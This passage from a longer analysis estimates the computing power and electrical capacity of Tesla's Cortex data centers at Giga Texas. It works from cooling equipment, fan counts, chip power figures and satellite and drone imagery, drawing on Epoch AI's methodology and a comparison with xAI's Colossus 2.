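People probably apply the 100,000 figure to both clusters together because the name changed. A 2024 statement about "Cortex" covered everything Tesla then called by that name, and someone who reads it after the split can easily take it for the total of the two buildings. Adding to the confusion, sergeycyw reported that the second Dojo computer was also supposed to reach about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

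Since April 2026, the number has been roughly right as a minimum for Cortex 1, measured in H100-equivalents. It is too low for Cortex 2 at the capacity Tesla expected, and it is less than half of the 230,000 that the two clusters would have together.

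## Estimating the size of the cluster from images

Every count of the chips in Cortex has come from Tesla or Musk. Outsiders can check these counts only roughly, by estimating the cluster's power from the equipment outside the building. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI routinely makes such estimates from satellite images, and much of its method also works with drone footage.

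### From fans to chips

The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the type of cooling. A cooling tower has one or more large fans, while an air-cooled chiller is a box with many small ones. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans. The analysts count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space the equipment takes up. They need images with pixels that cover 30 centimetres or less.

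Epoch AI has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas turn this capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling system has to remove along with the computers' heat. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence. The default for Tesla would therefore be 1.4.

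A third formula gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and network parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. If nobody has disclosed the chip model, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They calculate H100-equivalents by dividing the chips' combined speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second.

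Given the number of chips, one can solve the third formula for IT power. Epoch AI trusts that result more than an estimate from cooling, but it seldom knows the chip count.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 100 MW, the real figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its model was almost exactly right, and in other comparisons the model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had used the reference data to adjust the model, so some of this agreement is to be expected. An estimate based only on product specifications could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction.

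Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were actually part of air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. The same mistake is possible at Cortex 1, whose cooling is probably but not certainly evaporative.

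Independent sources can reveal such errors. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six sources, including the cooling equipment and reports of the site's power capacity. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### What drones add to satellite images

A drone can film a cooling unit from the side, showing the air inlets, pipes and water basin that help identify its type. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify cooling units and to work out when a data center has started running.

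Drone pilots can also visit often and fly below the clouds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent high-resolution satellite image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. It also reports that pictures taken from a low-flying aeroplane in 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

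Video can show whether a fan is turning, though a camera's frame rate can make a fast fan look slow or even still. Satellite analysts usually have to look for indirect signs. According to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026), analysts found snow in the fan openings of some chillers at an Alibaba data center in China. They concluded that those chillers were probably off, since warm air would have melted the snow.

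A thermal camera can show which units are giving off heat. It is less useful for measuring how many megawatts of heat a cooling tower releases, because much of that heat leaves in water vapour without warming the air much. Satellites can also take thermal images. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, which was launched in March 2026 and can resolve details down to 3.5 metres.

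The usual way to measure a fan from a drone is to compare it with an object of known size, but the object has to be at about the same height as the fan. Suppose the drone is 120 metres up, the fan is on a structure 25 metres high and you compare it with a truck on the ground. The fan is closer to the camera, so it will seem about 26% wider than it is, and its area will come out about 60% too large.

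### How many fans Cortex would need

One building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two large fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat for every 3 gallons a minute puts the capacity at about 212 MW, almost the same as the model's estimate.

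Each of the 14 fans therefore accounts for about 15 MW. At that rate, the 130 MW Musk planned for 2024 would require about nine fans, and his later target of 500 MW would require about 33.

These fan counts are minimums. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building at only 79 MW, or 5.6 MW per fan. Google probably installed spare towers, and in some conditions a tower can remove less heat than its rated capacity. According to data copied by Globaia, the computers at similar Google buildings in Council Bluffs, Iowa, were running close to full capacity when vapour was coming from five of each building's seven towers. At 5.6 MW per fan, 130 MW of IT power would take about 23 fans and 500 MW about 89.

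The only fan count for Cortex 1 comes from TechSpot, which reported three still being installed in June 2024. If they were as large as those in Omaha, they could remove about 45 MW of heat, using the higher figure. The 50,000 GPUs that Tesla reported in January 2025 need about 73 MW at full load. The finished system must therefore have had more fans, larger fans or additional cooling equipment.

Three fans could have been enough if each was about 7 metres across, assuming cooling capacity is proportional to fan area. But this is a loose rule. The fans at DUG's data center in Houston are four metres across and have just over half the area of the ones in Omaha, yet DUG expects each tower to cool only 1.5 MW of computers, about a quarter of Omaha's 5.6 MW per fan. Without the tower's model, an estimate based on Cortex's fan count can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

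### How much power the chips need

Tesla's chip counts can also be used to estimate the cluster's power draw. Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per GPU. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other computing equipment brings this to about 1.45 kW. That may be slightly high, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts 100,000 H100s at 139 MW, or 1.39 kW each.

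The table applies 1.45 kW to the counts that Tesla reported, as if every chip were an H100.

| H100s | IT power | Total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 | Total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 73 MW | 87 MW | 102 MW |
| 67,000 | 97 MW | 117 MW | 136 MW |
| 81,000 | 117 MW | 141 MW | 164 MW |
| 100,000 | 145 MW | 174 MW | 203 MW |

If Musk's 130 MW was total facility power, it would support about 64,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 75,000 at 1.2. If he meant IT power alone, it would support about 90,000. All three estimates fall short of the roughly 100,000 H100s and H200s he announced two months later, so that plan probably depended on part of the expansion to 500 MW.

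The 50,000 GPUs installed by late 2024 would have used well under 130 MW. The 67,000 installed by mid-2025 would have used about all 130 MW, if that figure included cooling. Tesla still added tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to Cortex 1 over the next nine months, so it either had more power than Musk suggested in his post or was installing more efficient chips.

The power figures that Tesla reported in July 2026 are harder to reconcile with its chip counts. Tesla reported more than 90 MW for Cortex 1 and, in April, more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about 0.9 kW per H100-equivalent. That is too little for a building full of H100s. Newer chips would lower the average, but the 67,000 H100s and H200s from 2025 would need 97 MW by themselves at full load. Tesla may have removed some of them, or its power figure may cover less equipment than Epoch AI's IT power does. Tesla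 may also have rounded down to well below the actual figure when it wrote "more than".

The figures for Cortex 2 are a better match. More than 115 MW for more than 130,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.88 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, give 0.85 kW, and that site uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The similarity suggests, but does not prove, that Cortex 2 uses them too.

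### Counting the racks in Musk's video

The indoor video that Musk posted in August 2024 allows a more direct count. Tom's Hardware estimated that it showed 16 to 20 rows of 16 racks, with eight GPU servers in each rack. This gave about 2,000 servers, which the site described as less than 3% of the planned cluster.

That percentage compares servers with GPUs. Tesla planned at the time for 70,000 chips and computers, and 2,000 is just under 3% of that. But a standard H100 server holds eight GPUs, so 2,000 servers would hold about 16,000, which is 23% of the plan and almost a third of the 50,000 GPUs that Tesla reported as installed the following January.

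The corrected count is plausible for a hall that was only partly in use. It is far below the 100,000 GPUs that Vice's *An Inside Look at Tesla's AI Supercluster in Texas* attributed to the cluster. At full load, 16,000 H100s would need about 23 MW of IT power.

The count is an estimate, because the rows were hard to tell apart in a short moving shot and some racks may have been empty or switched off. If there were 20 rows instead of 16, the total would be about 20,000 GPUs.

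### The test at Colossus 2

In January 2026 Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2, another of his data centers, was operational and was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", with an upgrade to 1.5 GW due in April. Two days later, Epoch AI published a satellite image and concluded that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reported that the visible equipment could remove only about 350 MW of heat. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

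Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in early April, 946 MW in mid-June and 1,246 MW by late November. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 to account for cooling and other needs, total facility power would have been about 590 to 690 MW in April and 1.1 to 1.3 GW in June. The site therefore passed a gigawatt between those two dates, which fits the May forecast.

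The images can be checked against a later securities filing by SpaceX, the site's owner, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers in a September 2025 image, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI matches the filing's second cluster, another 110,000 processors, to the site as it was in April. If that is right, xAI was running about a fifth of the 550,000 GPUs when Musk announced a gigawatt.

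Later estimates also drew on the power supply. By mid-May, Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and energy projects, put the site's gas turbines at about 1.3 GW, with an estimated 59 of them visible from space. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power and the cooling about 850 MW. Both figures are slightly below its main estimate of 946 MW, which is based mainly on the chips in the filing.

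The images were much more useful for showing what xAI had built than for predicting when it would build more. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February, which was about three months too early. Epoch AI made its later forecast, for May, after seeing how much cooling was still missing.

### Outside estimates for Giga Texas

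In November 2026, Cleanview's *Data centers in Texas* (2026) listed Tesla's data centers at Giga Texas with an operating capacity of 291 MW, the ninth-largest total in the state. Cleanview defines operating capacity as the electricity a campus is built to draw from the grid, including electricity for cooling.

Tesla's minimum figures for the two clusters add up to 205 MW. If that covers only computing equipment, a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 287 MW for the whole facility, almost exactly Cleanview's number. The match supports the view that Tesla's figures exclude cooling and other overhead. It is weaker evidence that the figures are accurate, because Cleanview may have used them in its own estimate. Cleanview says it builds its database from permits and other public documents and checks construction with satellite images.

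*Power & grid demand*, which reproduces data from Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters, gives a lower figure of 71 MW for 50,000 H100s at "Tesla Cortex Phase 1". That is 1.42 kW per chip, close to the ratio for other H100 and H200 clusters in the table, so someone probably calculated the figure from the chip count rather than estimating it from images.

Cortex is large enough to qualify for Epoch AI's newer, image-based database. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database generally covers sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete. In its summaries, Epoch AI names only the largest sites, each with at least three times the power of Tesla's two clusters together. It estimates that the full database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a large site could still be missing from it.

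### What the images leave out

Images taken from above the roof cannot show how many chips are inside, which models they are or what they are doing. For this reason, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the chips can't be seen but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity. It adds that pictures taken during construction can sometimes show how the racks will be arranged. Cortex 1 still had no ground floor in April 2024, when most of its roof was missing, so images from that month probably showed little about the rack layout.

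Equipment outside the building may be idle, and a turning fan does not show how heavily loaded the computers are. Even at full load, a cluster could be training one large model or running many unrelated jobs.

A car factory shares the Giga Texas site, which further complicates estimates. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data center may serve something else, as Tesla's switchyard partly does. The factory also has its own cooling towers. An analyst who attributed all of this equipment to Cortex would greatly overestimate its size. Cortex 2 is easier to assess because it has a separate building with cooling equipment around it.

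Finally, each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power runs about 720 H100s at Colossus 1 and Blackwell chips equal to nearly 1,180 H100s at Colossus 2. A correct estimate of 90 MW for Cortex 1 could therefore mean around 65,000 H100-equivalents if Tesla had used only H100s, or 106,000 if it had used only Blackwell chips.
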